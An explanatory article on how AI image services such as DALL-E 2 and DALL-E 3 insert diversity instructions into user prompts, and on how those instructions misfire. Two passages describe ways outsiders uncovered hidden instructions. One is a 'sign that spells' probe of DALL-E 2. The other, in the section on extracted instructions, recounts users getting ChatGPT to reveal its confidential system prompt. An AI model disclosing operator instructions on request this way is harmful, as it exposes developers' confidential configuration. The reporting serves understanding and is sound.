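# How AI services insert value instructions into image requests, and why those instructions misfire

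## Why image services change a request before drawing it

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many people use one through a chat service such as ChatGPT or Gemini, where they type a request like "draw me a firefighter". The image model often receives different text from what they typed. On several services, a component between the user and the image model lengthens the request, removes names that company policy prohibits, and may add words about the gender or ethnicity of the people in the picture.

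Image services change requests partly to get better pictures from short requests and partly to vary the people shown. When nobody specifies whom to draw, image models produce a narrow range of people, and developers have found it easier to change the request than the model.

### How a model fills the gaps in a prompt

Developers train an image model on a very large number of captioned pictures, and it learns statistical associations between words and what the pictures show. A text encoder converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the request's content, and an image generator turns random noise into a picture that fits those numbers. The noise differs each time, so the same prompt gives a different picture on each attempt.

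Every prompt leaves something out. "A firefighter", for example, doesn't specify the person's sex, age or skin colour. A written story could leave these features open for pages, but a photorealistic portrait has to show them all. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out a feature the image must show. The model has only the prompt and the noise to work from, so it has to fill in the missing feature from its training. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) describes how this happens with "a photo of a surgeon" and "a photo of a nurse". Patterns from training determine what the person looks like, whether or not those patterns match the people who hold the jobs today.

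The training pictures are only part of the cause. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) point out that developers also filter the pictures, tune the model toward outputs that people like, and adjust the finished product for appeal. Their audit covered 27 image generators from 2022 to 2026, with prompts that named a person's occupation, sex or ethnicity but never mentioned looks. A sample of the faces was rated by 550 American adults. For each of the 23 generators with enough rated images, they rated the faces as more attractive, on average, than photographs of real people. Few users who ask for a pharmacist would think to specify how attractive the pharmacist should be, so the system usually determines that itself.

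### The defaults in 2026

Newer models follow instructions far better than the models of 2022, but recent measurements provide little evidence that this has solved the problem.

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model received four prompts 400 times each: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all followed by "photorealistic". DeepFace, an open-source program that estimates gender and race from a face, classed 95.9% of the Gemini faces and 96.9% of the GPT faces as white. It classed 93.7% of the Gemini faces as women, compared with 29.4% of the GPT faces. GPT's gender split also varied with the wording, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone".

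DeepFace estimated the labels from appearance, and it has only two gender categories. It is also hard to tell where the defaults come from, because Balestrio treated both systems as black boxes. The figures describe the output of Google's and OpenAI's interfaces, including the effect of any component the companies may have put in front of the image model. Balestrio suggests that Gemini's surplus of women may be a deliberate correction that overshot. That is possible, but the data cannot confirm or rule it out.

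Gupta and Brown avoided this difficulty by running four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of freely downloadable models, on their own computer rather than through a company's service. They asked each version for 20 occupations in five phrasings, with 20 images per phrasing, for 8,000 images in all. DeepFace classed 59.1% of the people as white, and the share rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest. It classed 76.4% as male. That share went both up and down across versions, falling from 81.0% to 70.1% between the last two. Women hold 48% of American jobs in the sciences, but they appeared in only 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the version.

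The difference between Gupta and Brown's 59.1% and Balestrio's 96% does not show that the commercial models are worse, because one study asked for workers in named jobs and the other for an unspecified person. Gupta and Brown also tested models that are now fairly old, and they did not compare the racial make-up of their images with that of the workforce, so their figure does not measure how far the images depart from reality.

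*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial systems with short scenes written around stereotypes that earlier researchers had collected. The scenes left out the relevant attribute, and a vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. Asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four models in the test drew a white couple. The averages are high by design, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705 candidates, in which another model, Qwen-Image, had already leaned toward the stereotype. Before that selection, only about a third of the scenes did. The scores show that the newer commercial models share many of Qwen-Image's defaults, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter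 one.

### Where a developer can act

A developer who dislikes these defaults can change the training data, train the model further, change the request, or alter the finished image.

Changing the training data means adding pictures, removing them, or altering how often each kind appears. This addresses the cause of the problem, but the side effects are hard to foresee. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document describing the system's risks and safeguards, gives an example. Filters meant to keep sexual imagery out of the training set had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. OpenAI then loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones.

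Further training adjusts the model after its initial training without changing the data, for instance by adding a goal that rewards a balanced mix of genders or by attaching a small extra module for one attribute. The developer has to know which attributes to balance before this training starts. Defaults are also hard to trace to their causes. Alvero and colleagues found that the attractiveness of generated faces changed from one release to the next, but could not say why, because data, tuning, filtering and architecture all changed with each release.

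After the model generates an image, a developer can inspect it and withhold it. This works for nudity or gore, because one picture is enough to identify them. It works poorly for demographic defaults, because a single portrait of a white male surgeon has nothing wrong with it and the skew is visible only across many portraits. Each rejected image also wastes the computing time used to make it.

The remaining option is to change the request, which OpenAI already processes for other purposes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against company policy before it goes to the image model, and a second model that monitors both the text and images that go in and the picture that comes out. These checks exist to block forbidden content, and the card does not discuss the demographic make-up of permitted images. But because users' text already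 passes through a language model, a developer who wants to add a sentence about diversity has a convenient place to do so.

Developers change the request mostly for practical reasons. They can write an instruction in plain English in minutes, without retraining the image model, and delete it if it works badly. A company that rents its image model from another firm, and so cannot retrain it, can still edit the requests it sends.

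Inserting instructions also adds little computing time. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested a method in which a language model writes a new instruction for every request. It raised computing time to 1.05 times the normal level on Qwen-Image and 1.23 times on SANA1.5, another open model. A fixed instruction should add even less, since it only lengthens a text that the language model has to process anyway. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for releasing its product without a second rewriting step, although that step had scored better on its internal tests. It said that "just tuning the system prompt" struck the better balance between performance, complexity and delay.

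The method depends on the image model following the new words, and Dai and colleagues found that it doesn't always do so. In scenes where Qwen-Image had drawn the stereotype every time unasked, it followed 97% of requests that named the stereotypical attribute but only 54% of requests that named the opposite one. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every image they sampled. The more often Qwen-Image had drawn the stereotype unasked, the wider the gap between the two success rates. In scenes where it had never done so, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time.

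### From the user to the image model

The rewriting layer is the component that changes a user's request before the image model receives it. Some sources call its work prompt expansion, prompt transformation or prompt revision. The layer can be a few lines of code that append a word, but in most current systems of this kind it contains a language model, called the rewriter. The rewriter receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer, ahead of the user's message. The layer's output, which the image model works from, is called the revised prompt.

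The last of these terms comes from OpenAI's current documentation for programmers. OpenAI tells them that when a program requests an image through a language model, that model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance", and the new wording comes back in a field called "revised_prompt". OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also describes a second route, in which a program names the image model directly and sends it a single prompt. The language model's role in ChatGPT has grown. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about "a basic prompt" before the image appears.

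An instruction in the system prompt may concern sharpness, layout or length. One that serves a social or ethical aim, such as varying the gender and ethnicity of the people in a picture, is a value directive. A value directive that applies to every request of a broad kind, with no test of whether it suits the case, is a blanket directive. "Vary the ethnicity of people in images" is an example. Adding "unless the request implies it" means the directive is no longer blanket, but the result then depends heavily on how well the rewriter judges what a request implies.

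In an example OpenAI published in 2023, a user typed "A portrait of a veterinarian" into ChatGPT. The request names a profession and a type of picture but doesn't describe the person, the animal or the room. ChatGPT, acting as the rewriter, received the request and OpenAI's system prompt and wrote several more detailed scenes, which DALL-E 3, the image model, then drew. OpenAI did not show the revised prompts beside the pictures, but one might have read "Photo of a middle-aged Black woman in a white coat, examining a spaniel in a bright clinic".

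OpenAI published two rows of results for this five-word request, one from before it tuned the instructions to counter bias and one from after. The user's words were the same in both, and the difference came from the instructions.

| Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| User | – | "A portrait of a veterinarian" |
| Rewriter | The system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's message | The revised prompt |
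| Image model | The revised prompt and random noise | A picture |
| Image check | The picture | The picture, or a refusal |

The image model in this chain never receives the user's sentence. If the revised prompt mentions a Black woman, the model cannot detect whether the user asked for her or the developer's instructions added her, so it treats the words the same way in either case. The rewriter finishes the revised prompt before any picture exists.

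Some open models join the two parts more tightly. In Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, as Park and colleagues describe them, a language model does the work of the text encoder, and it hands the image generator an embedding instead of a readable sentence. They write the process as two steps:

$$e = f(u; s), \qquad x = g(e, \varepsilon)$$

Here $u$ is the user's prompt, $s$ the system prompt, $e$ the embedding, $\varepsilon$ the random noise and $x$ the picture. The system prompt enters at the first step, so changing $s$ can change the picture even if $u$ and the image generator $g$ stay the same. This is true even if $s$ contains no value directive, and a system prompt meant only to add richer detail can introduce stereotypes. This design also produces no revised prompt for the user to read.

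## Adding words to the prompt in DALL-E 2

A rewriting layer can work without a language model. OpenAI put an early one in front of DALL-E 2, an image model it opened to a limited group of researchers and industry users in April 2022. Some of these users flagged biased pictures. On 18 July, OpenAI announced "a new technique" meant to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population".

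OpenAI said the technique worked "at the system level" and applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, for example "firefighter". It did not explain what the technique did to the prompt or the model. Two days later, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) repeated the description with "CEO" as the example. On the same page, OpenAI invited a million people from the waiting list to use the service and let them sell the pictures they made.

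OpenAI supported the announcement with one figure from an internal evaluation. After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the number of users or prompts, or the two percentages behind the ratio. If the ratio compares two shares of answers, the earlier share was at most about 8%, because the later one cannot exceed 100%. The claim would fit a rise from 1% to 12% as well as one from 8% to 96%.

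The figure also measures only whether people noticed variety, not whether the pictures suited the requests or the mix of people was accurate, although accuracy was the stated aim. A layer that added a random ethnicity to every picture could score well even where the ethnicity made no sense. The world's population is also an odd standard for pictures of firefighters, who are not a random sample of it.

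### How outsiders found the added words

According to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022), DALL-E 2's pictures showed a more even spread of gender and race after 18 July than before. On the day of the announcement, Andy Baio posted an experiment on Twitter and concluded that OpenAI was attaching words about gender or race to some prompts. He had given DALL-E 2 only the words "a sign that spells", and it returned pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". His explanation was simpler than what an outsider could reasonably have assumed, which was that OpenAI had changed how it sampled pictures from the model or had shifted the associations the model had learned.

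Other users ran similar tests. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* included pictures from two of them, identified only as Benjamin and Richard. Benjamin's prompt was "person holding a sign that says", and Richard's was similar but asked for pixel art.

The test depends on ending the prompt where the sign's text should come, as in "a person holding a sign that says". If the layer adds "black" at the end, the image model receives "a person holding a sign that says black" and paints the word on the sign, where the user can read it. If the layer adds the same word to "a photo of a teacher", the model draws a Black teacher, and the user can't tell whether an added word or chance produced that result.

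Image models also tend to put text in their pictures without being asked. AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*, a blog post about informal experiments with DALL-E 2, gives the example of a Halifax pier that might come out covered in garbled versions of "Halifax". This tendency supports Baio's conclusion, because he had not typed the words that appeared on his signs. It also means a word added at the front of the prompt could have ended up on the sign, so the signs are weaker evidence that the layer added words at the end.

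DALL-E 2 may have produced the words on its own, perhaps because its training pictures included protest signs. It would have helped to run the same prompt before 18 July, or to run "a Black woman holding a sign that says", which should not have triggered the technique because it specifies both attributes. Offert and Phan report neither check. Still, the words on Baio's signs closely matched the two attributes OpenAI had named that day, and words added to the prompt are by far the most likely explanation.

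The signs provide little information about how often the layer added words. Suppose it added one for a share $q$ of pictures, and the model painted an added word legibly in a share $r$ of those. The share of pictures with a revealing sign would then be

$$q \times r$$

The share of pictures with such signs doesn't show how often the layer added a word. If one picture in ten had a sign, the layer might have added a word every time, with the model usually failing to paint it, or added one only a tenth of the time, with the model always painting it. Failures were probably common, since DALL-E 2 spelled badly. Offert and Phan note that it often produced the right letters for a word in the wrong order. The Daily Beast says only that the words appeared "occasionally".

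The test also can't reveal the full list of words or the rule for choosing among them. Offert and Phan call the keywords "randomized", which is a reasonable guess, but a handful of signs isn't enough to tell whether every group was equally likely, or whether the layer chose a new word for each of the four pictures a prompt returned. It is also unclear what triggered the added words, because OpenAI said the technique applied to prompts describing a person, and "a sign that spells" doesn't mention one.

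### The unchanged model

Offert and Phan mainly object that OpenAI left the model unchanged. The technique, they write, "did not fix the model but the user". They argue that when the model drew white people by default, it was accurately reproducing the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture, not making a statistical error. In their view, the hidden keywords concealed that history just as OpenAI was turning the model into a commercial product.

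Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, was more sympathetic to the fix. She told The Daily Beast that it was "a band-aid" and agreed that the bias was still in the system. But she argued that people see only the output, and she preferred the new results to pictures of nothing but white men.

For pictures of people at work, the evidence supports Fiesler. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that DALL-E responded to prompts about occupations with a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. But other stereotypes remained. DALL-E made an African man's house look simpler and more worn-down than an American man's. When asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed a visibly disabled person who appeared to be listening to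 someone else in charge. Bianchi and colleagues selected these as striking examples from the first page of results, so they do not show how common the problem was. But adding a word like "Black" or "female" to the prompt would not correct the stereotype in either example, and Offert and Phan's objection is strongest in cases like these.

*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) compared DALL-E 2 with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. In October 2022, the researchers asked each system for a "portrait of a person", then added adjectives such as "powerful", "poor" and "friendly", generating 408 images per system. With the plain prompt, all three systems tended toward lighter skin, though DALL-E 2 did so the least. When adjectives were added, DALL-E 2 drew people with a wide range of skin colours, but most were men and most were young.

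OpenAI had not claimed to vary age. The surplus of men is more surprising, because gender was one of the two attributes the technique was supposed to cover. The layer may have added gender words too rarely, or the words may have had no effect on the images. Fraser and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts may explain the more even spread of skin colours, but they had no images from before July to compare, and the three systems also differed in their training data.

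DALL-E 2 sometimes ignored words in the prompt that specified race or gender. According to *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), the model produced pictures of white people for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator". When prompts specified a male or female worker, 5% of its images showed the opposite gender.

### What a word-adding rule misses

As OpenAI describes it, the rule applies when a prompt leaves out race and gender, regardless of whether varying them would suit the request.

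A rule like this adds words without regard to what the sentence means. It treats "a person holding a sign that says" the same way as "a photo of a teacher", which is why the sign test worked. Even in a more ordinary prompt, such as "a firefighter carrying a dog", adding "black" to the end may make the model draw a black dog. Checking whether a prompt specifies gender is also difficult. OpenAI did not explain how its check worked, but one based on a short list of words might recognise "woman" and miss "nun" or "my grandfather".

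The setting in a prompt can also determine what people should look like without mentioning race. "A wedding in a Japanese farming village in 1750" leaves much less open than "a wedding", but neither prompt contains a racial term. A rule that checks only for such terms would treat both as incomplete.

Whether the added words help also depends on the user's purpose. OpenAI's beta announcement mentions people who planned to illustrate children's books and storyboard films. They need the same character in every picture, and a hidden word that varies between pictures could change the character's race or gender partway through the story. Someone who wants a varied set of stock photographs might welcome that variation. Both could type the same prompt, so a rule based only on the prompt cannot distinguish them. The illustrator could avoid the problem by specifying the character's race and gender,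 but only if they knew that leaving them out mattered.

A language model can take more of this into account, and for DALL-E 3 OpenAI used ChatGPT to rewrite requests.

### Phrases that ask for fairness

Researchers also tried asking for fair treatment without naming a group. They hoped that a phrase such as "irrespective of gender" would lead the model to treat a description as one that could apply to anyone. The 2023 pilot study *Diversity is Not a One-Way Street*, by Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, tested whether this worked equally well in both directions.

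They used three pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tended to produce lighter-skinned people and the other darker-skinned people:

| Prompts that tended toward lighter skin | Prompts that tended toward darker skin |
|---|---|
| a wealthy person | a low-income person |
| a lawyer | a felon |
| a person wearing a suit | a person wearing a basketball jersey |

The three researchers gave DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion three versions of each prompt. The first was plain, the second ended with a phrase such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of skin color", and the third ended with only the words "skin color". They then rated the skin colour in 12 images for each version on a scale from lighter to darker, and averaged their ratings.

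The phrase shifted skin tone in only one direction. It made the wealthy people, lawyers and suit-wearers darker-skinned on average, as intended, but it also increased the share of darker-skinned people among the felons, low-income people and jersey-wearers, who were already disproportionately dark-skinned. For "a lawyer", every image from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion showed a person with darker skin, which replaced one uniform result with another. Fraser and colleagues wanted images that covered the range of people a prompt could describe.

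The short version, "skin color", had about the same effect as the full sentence, which suggests that the models responded to those two words, not the grammar around them. Fraser and colleagues trace the effect to captions, which rarely mention what the writer considers normal. A yellow banana is just "a banana", while a blue one is "a blue banana". If caption writers mention skin colour mainly when the person is not white, a model will learn to associate the phrase with darker skin. When the researchers searched for "skin color" in LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned pictures used to train many image models, they found mostly darker-skinned people. Their early tests with gender were less conclusive, and a search for "gender" returned mostly covers of gender studies textbooks.

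The study was small, and the researchers chose prompts that already produced skewed results. The DALL-E 2 results are also harder to interpret than the others because OpenAI's own technique was probably active during the test, and nobody outside the company knew whether a prompt containing "skin color" would switch it off.

Bianchi and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added "from diverse cultures" to prompts for Stable Diffusion. The phrase could make images of software developers and flight attendants more varied. But in 100 images each of "exotic" and "terrorist" faces, the exotic people still tended to have darker skin and the terrorists still had features associated with the Middle East. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model treated "diverse" as meaning different from white Americans. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) later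 examined how such phrases can also make pictures of historical groups less accurate.

Adding the name of a group could avoid the one-way effect, because a layer can add "white" or "man" as easily as "Black" or "woman". It is unknown whether OpenAI's layer ever added "white" or "man". Neither is among the words that Offert and Phan list from Baio's signs, but that list is too short to show that OpenAI left them out. If OpenAI did leave them out, its layer would have had the same one-way effect as the phrases. It could have made pictures of CEOs more varied, but for "a felon" it could only have reduced the number of white men.

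## How DALL-E 3 has a language model rewrite the request

In October 2023, OpenAI added DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT. A user described a picture in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, turned the description into one or more prompts for DALL-E 3. Because GPT-4 could interpret the whole request, it could attach a word like "Black" to a particular person instead of adding it to the end of the sentence. It could also change far more of the request than a rule that only added words.

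### From the request to the picture

OpenAI outlined the rewriting process in DALL-E 3's system card but did not publish the instructions. It tuned GPT-4's rewriting to make vague requests detailed. GPT-4 also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and added specific attributes to descriptions of people.

The rewriting was one of several safeguards. ChatGPT could refuse a request, a classifier looked for messages that broke OpenAI's rules, and blocklists caught prohibited terms. After DALL-E 3 drew a picture, other classifiers could withhold it.

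OpenAI calls adding specific attributes to a prompt "grounding". For example, "an orange cat dancing to calypso music" specifies the cat's colour and the kind of music, which "a cat dancing to music" leaves open. For prompts about people, OpenAI was mainly concerned with race and gender. In principle, GPT-4 added these only to ungrounded prompts, so a request for "an elderly Korean woman" should have produced an image of an elderly Korean woman.

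OpenAI added the diversity instructions after an early trial with a small group of users. The people in the trial's pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe more varied people. It called this a conscious choice and acknowledged that the resulting mix might not match the population of any particular culture or region. For DALL-E 2, it had announced a different aim, which was to reflect the diversity of the world's population.

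In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar, and specified only the man's race. DALL-E 3 drew the woman as a similar race when the prompt called the man Asian, but not when it called him African. A rewriter can avoid this uneven influence by describing each person separately.

Replacing public figures' names worked less well. In OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 changed Kim Jong-un to "a political leader", LeBron James to "a professional basketball player" and Nelson Mandela to "a well-respected elderly black politician". But an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew recognisable public figures from prompts that named nobody. OpenAI responded by refusing more requests, lengthening its blocklist and adding a classifier that checked finished pictures for famous faces.

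It then tried the improved system on 500 requests from the trial that were especially likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the requests, and the image component refused another 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% produced a picture without a public figure. Most of the requests were refused, so rewriting alone would have been a weak safeguard.

### Why DALL-E 3 needed long prompts

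OpenAI also had a technical reason to rewrite requests. Betker, Goh and colleagues explain in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that they trained DALL-E 3 mostly on long captions written by another model.

Captions from the web tend to name the main subject of a picture and leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen or the number and position of objects. Some barely describe the picture. For example, one photograph of a bathroom came with little more than the web address of a plumbing shop. Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model to write fuller descriptions, and its caption for the same photograph mentioned a white freestanding bathtub, three pendant lights and a potted plant.

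To test whether such captions helped, the researchers trained otherwise identical image models on web captions, short generated captions and long generated captions, then scored how closely each model's pictures matched their descriptions. Models trained on either kind of generated caption scored slightly higher than the one trained on web captions when judged against web captions, and much higher when judged against long captions. Scores also rose with the share of generated captions, up to 95%, the highest share tried. The researchers used that share for DALL-E 3, and the other 5% of its captions came from people.

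This training had a drawback, because an image model works best on prompts that resemble its training captions. Betker and colleagues give the example of a model whose training captions all began with a space, which would work badly on a prompt that didn't. A model trained on paragraph-long captions has a similar problem with a short prompt like "a firefighter". The researchers concluded that they would have to give DALL-E 3 only highly descriptive prompts, and found that GPT-4 could produce these from short ones. They call this "upsampling".

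OpenAI measured the benefit of rewriting on DrawBench, a set of prompts designed to expose common failures of image models. GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, judged whether each picture matched the original prompt. The table gives the share of pictures that GPT-V marked as correct.

| Image model | Original prompts | Prompts lengthened by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
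| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL-E 3 gained 10.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for DALL-E 2 and 4.2 for Stable Diffusion XL. This is consistent with training on long captions having made DALL-E 3 better suited to long prompts. But length was probably not the only cause, because some DrawBench prompts contain scrambled spelling or confusing relationships, which GPT-4 clarified as it lengthened the text. GPT-V was also an imperfect judge, doing no better than chance on tasks such as counting objects.

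Betker and colleagues published the instructions they gave GPT-4 to rewrite requests. The instructions set a length of 15 to 80 words and don't mention race, gender or diversity. Even so, their sample answer for "a man holding a sword" describes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest. So the rewriter was choosing what people look like even without a value instruction. It may also add characters. Another sample answer gives a frog playing dominoes a jacket, jeans and an elderly raccoon as an opponent.

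### The instructions that users extracted

ChatGPT's own instructions for DALL-E 3 were much longer, and the public knows them only because users asked ChatGPT to reveal them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed a full copy. ChatGPT had given different accounts the same text, so the model probably did not invent it, but OpenAI had not confirmed that it was genuine.

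Much of the text is practical. The rewriter should translate requests into English, start each caption by naming the type of image, and write more than three sentences of concrete detail. If the user doesn't say how many pictures they want, the rewriter should write four captions "as diverse as possible".

The value directive begins "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people". The rewriter must state each person's descent and gender directly. These choices should be "grounded in reality", which the directive explains to mean that people in a given occupation should not all have the same gender or race. The rewriter may use the words "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three, so it cannot ask for "a diverse couple" and leave the details to the image model.

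The rewriter should still leave memes, the origins of fictional characters and unseen people alone, keep the number of people the user asked for, and maintain "the original prompt's intent". But no line specifically covers requests where the place or period already determines what the people should look like. The directive is therefore nearly a blanket one, and only the general line about intent protects a historical or local setting.

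The rules on names are stricter. The rewriter must silently replace any reference to a specific person with a generic description, even if it doesn't recognise the name or the user has asked it not to change the prompt. It must also replace titles that could identify someone, so "president" becomes "politician" and "Pope" becomes "religious figure".

Other copies of the instructions differ on how the rewriter should choose attributes. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one user posted a passage almost identical to The Decoder's, and another posted a version they attributed to ChatGPT.

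| Point | Version in The Decoder | Version attributed to ChatGPT on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "ALL images with people" | "depictions with people" |
| Attributes | Descent and gender of each person | Descent and gender of each person |
| Choice of descent | No fixed proportions | Every descent equally likely |
| "Various" and "diverse" | Only for groups of more than three | Never |

The second version lists six examples of descents: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. If a rewriter chose evenly from that list, it would describe a third of people as white, because "Caucasian" and "White" mean roughly the same thing, and it would never describe anyone as East Asian. GPT-4 could have used other descents, since these are only examples, but the duplication suggests that nobody had worked out what mix of people the rule would produce.

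OpenAI's system card confirms that ChatGPT rewrote prompts, added race and gender to descriptions of people, and removed the names of public figures. It does not confirm the wording, the equal probabilities or the list of descents. OpenAI also says that grounding applies only when a prompt is ungrounded, while the extracted directive covers all images with people without stating that condition.

The rewritten prompts are better evidence of what the rewriter did. OpenAI's interface for programmers, the API, returned the text it had sent to DALL-E 3. The forum thread began with a request for a happy child named Kate making pizza with her friends. In the revised prompt, Kate became "a jubilant Caucasian girl who shall remain anonymous", and her friends became a Hispanic boy, a South Asian girl, a Black boy and a Middle-Eastern girl. These changes fit the directive on descent and gender and the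 rule against names, although Kate was not a public figure and her name could hardly have identified anyone.

### The second rewriting step that OpenAI left out

OpenAI tested whether another language model could improve the prompts that GPT-4 had written. It compared a system prompt from before the tuning with the tuned one, trying each with and without a second model that rewrote GPT-4's output. The second model was either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, an older model that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose).

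| System prompt | No second step | Second step with GPT-4 | Second step with fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 does not mean that the rewriter handled 64% of users' requests correctly.

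OpenAI first deployed the tuned system prompt with no second step, which scored 64.0. Tuning had added 3.2 points, and a second step would have added another 11.3 with GPT-4 or 13.1 with GPT-3.5. Even the untuned prompt scored higher with a second step than the tuned prompt did without one. Tuning still helped when there was a second step, raising the score by 3.7 points with GPT-4 and 6.0 with GPT-3.5.

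OpenAI cited delay, performance and user experience as reasons for the simpler design. DALL-E 3 could not start generating an image until the prompt was finished, so a second step would have made every user wait longer, including those who had asked for a landscape.

The system card doesn't explain why a second step helped so much. One plausible reason is that GPT-4 had to follow a conversation and a long list of other rules while it wrote the first version, whereas the second model had only a finished prompt to work on. GPT-3.5's good result fits this explanation because it suggests that training for a narrow task made up for weaker general ability.

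OpenAI also gives an example of a request that could get past the diversity instructions. It asked ChatGPT for four pictures of two people who work at "The Bank of the People", holding signs that say "we the people". The request doesn't specify their race or gender, so GPT-4 should have added both. If it didn't, a second model might have detected the omission.

A second model might also have made the opposite mistake more common by adding attributes where they didn't belong. OpenAI says only that extra rewriting could improve compliance with its guidelines and "produce more varied prompts". It published one combined score for each set-up, so the table doesn't show how often each kind of mistake occurred. The table also omits the number of test prompts, so the half-point gap between the two models under the untuned prompt may be due to chance.

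### Details that don't belong

Over-grounding means adding attributes that a prompt doesn't need. OpenAI wrote that it had trouble with this "especially during early iterations" and published some of the results.

In one pair of pictures, an elderly man with tan skin reads a newspaper in a park. The prompts are identical except that one calls him Japanese. Adding that word changed the man's ethnicity, as intended, but also changed the blurred park behind him, because DALL-E 3 had learned to associate "Japanese" with places as well as faces. A rewriter that specifies people's descent to vary who appears in a scene may therefore also change the setting to another country.

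The potato kingdom is a stranger case. One prompt describes tiny potato kings on thrones, overlooking farms and villages made of potatoes. Another puts a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. OpenAI presented this as a request that needed no grounding because its characters were not human. It reported that the rewriter also added people to other scenes and gave human characteristics to non-human things.

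The line "Adjust only human descriptions" and the rule against changing the number of people, both in the extracted instructions, would address both problems. OpenAI may have added them after seeing pictures like these, though the order of events isn't public. They could not fully solve the problems, because under the same instructions GPT-4 also had to describe every part of the image in detail and create "diverse, inclusive, and exploratory scenes", which could lead it to add a crowd.

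Over-grounding can also spoil a picture in which everyone is human. A developer building a journaling application posted an example on OpenAI's forum under the title *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*. The developer had told the application a story from their childhood, set on a farm in the early 1990s. ChatGPT turned the story into a prompt about a ten-year-old boy, his parents and younger brother, and a passing driver named Leroy Cook, whose pickup truck was soaked by a burst of water from the road.

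The API then rewrote that prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3. It kept the farm, the engine and the truck but made the boy Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father Black and his younger brother white. It also removed Leroy Cook's name and made him a Middle-Eastern man. The developer acknowledged that the original prompt had not specified anyone's race or the country, and thought the picture showed little of the added variety.

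This is one user's account of one request, so it cannot show how often DALL-E 3 did this. It does show the weakness of choosing a descent for each person separately. Suppose a rewriter followed the equal-probability rule literally, drawing from the six listed labels and treating "Caucasian" and "White" as the same group. The chance that all four members of a family would share a descent is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4 + 4\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^4 \approx 0.015$$

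Only about 1.5% of four-person families would then share a descent. Language models don't choose words this evenly, and the API may not have used that version of the rule. But any rule that treats relatives as unrelated individuals would produce a similar result.

DALL-E 3's API was still producing such families in January 2025, according to revised prompts collected for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026). Asked for "a family", the rewriter described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle-Eastern toddler. That request named no setting, but the rewriter could use one when it was given. Asked in Arabic for a person doing sports in Egypt, it described "an individual of Egyptian descent" running beside the Nile.

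### OpenAI's later image systems

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o, the model that by then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the new generator's defaults with those of DALL-E 3. OpenAI used prompts that did not specify race or gender, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and generated 20 pictures for each prompt. An automated evaluation then classified the people in the pictures. The table gives the results for prompts that asked for one person.

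| Result | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People classified as male | 86% | 79% |
| People classified as white | 90% | 67% |
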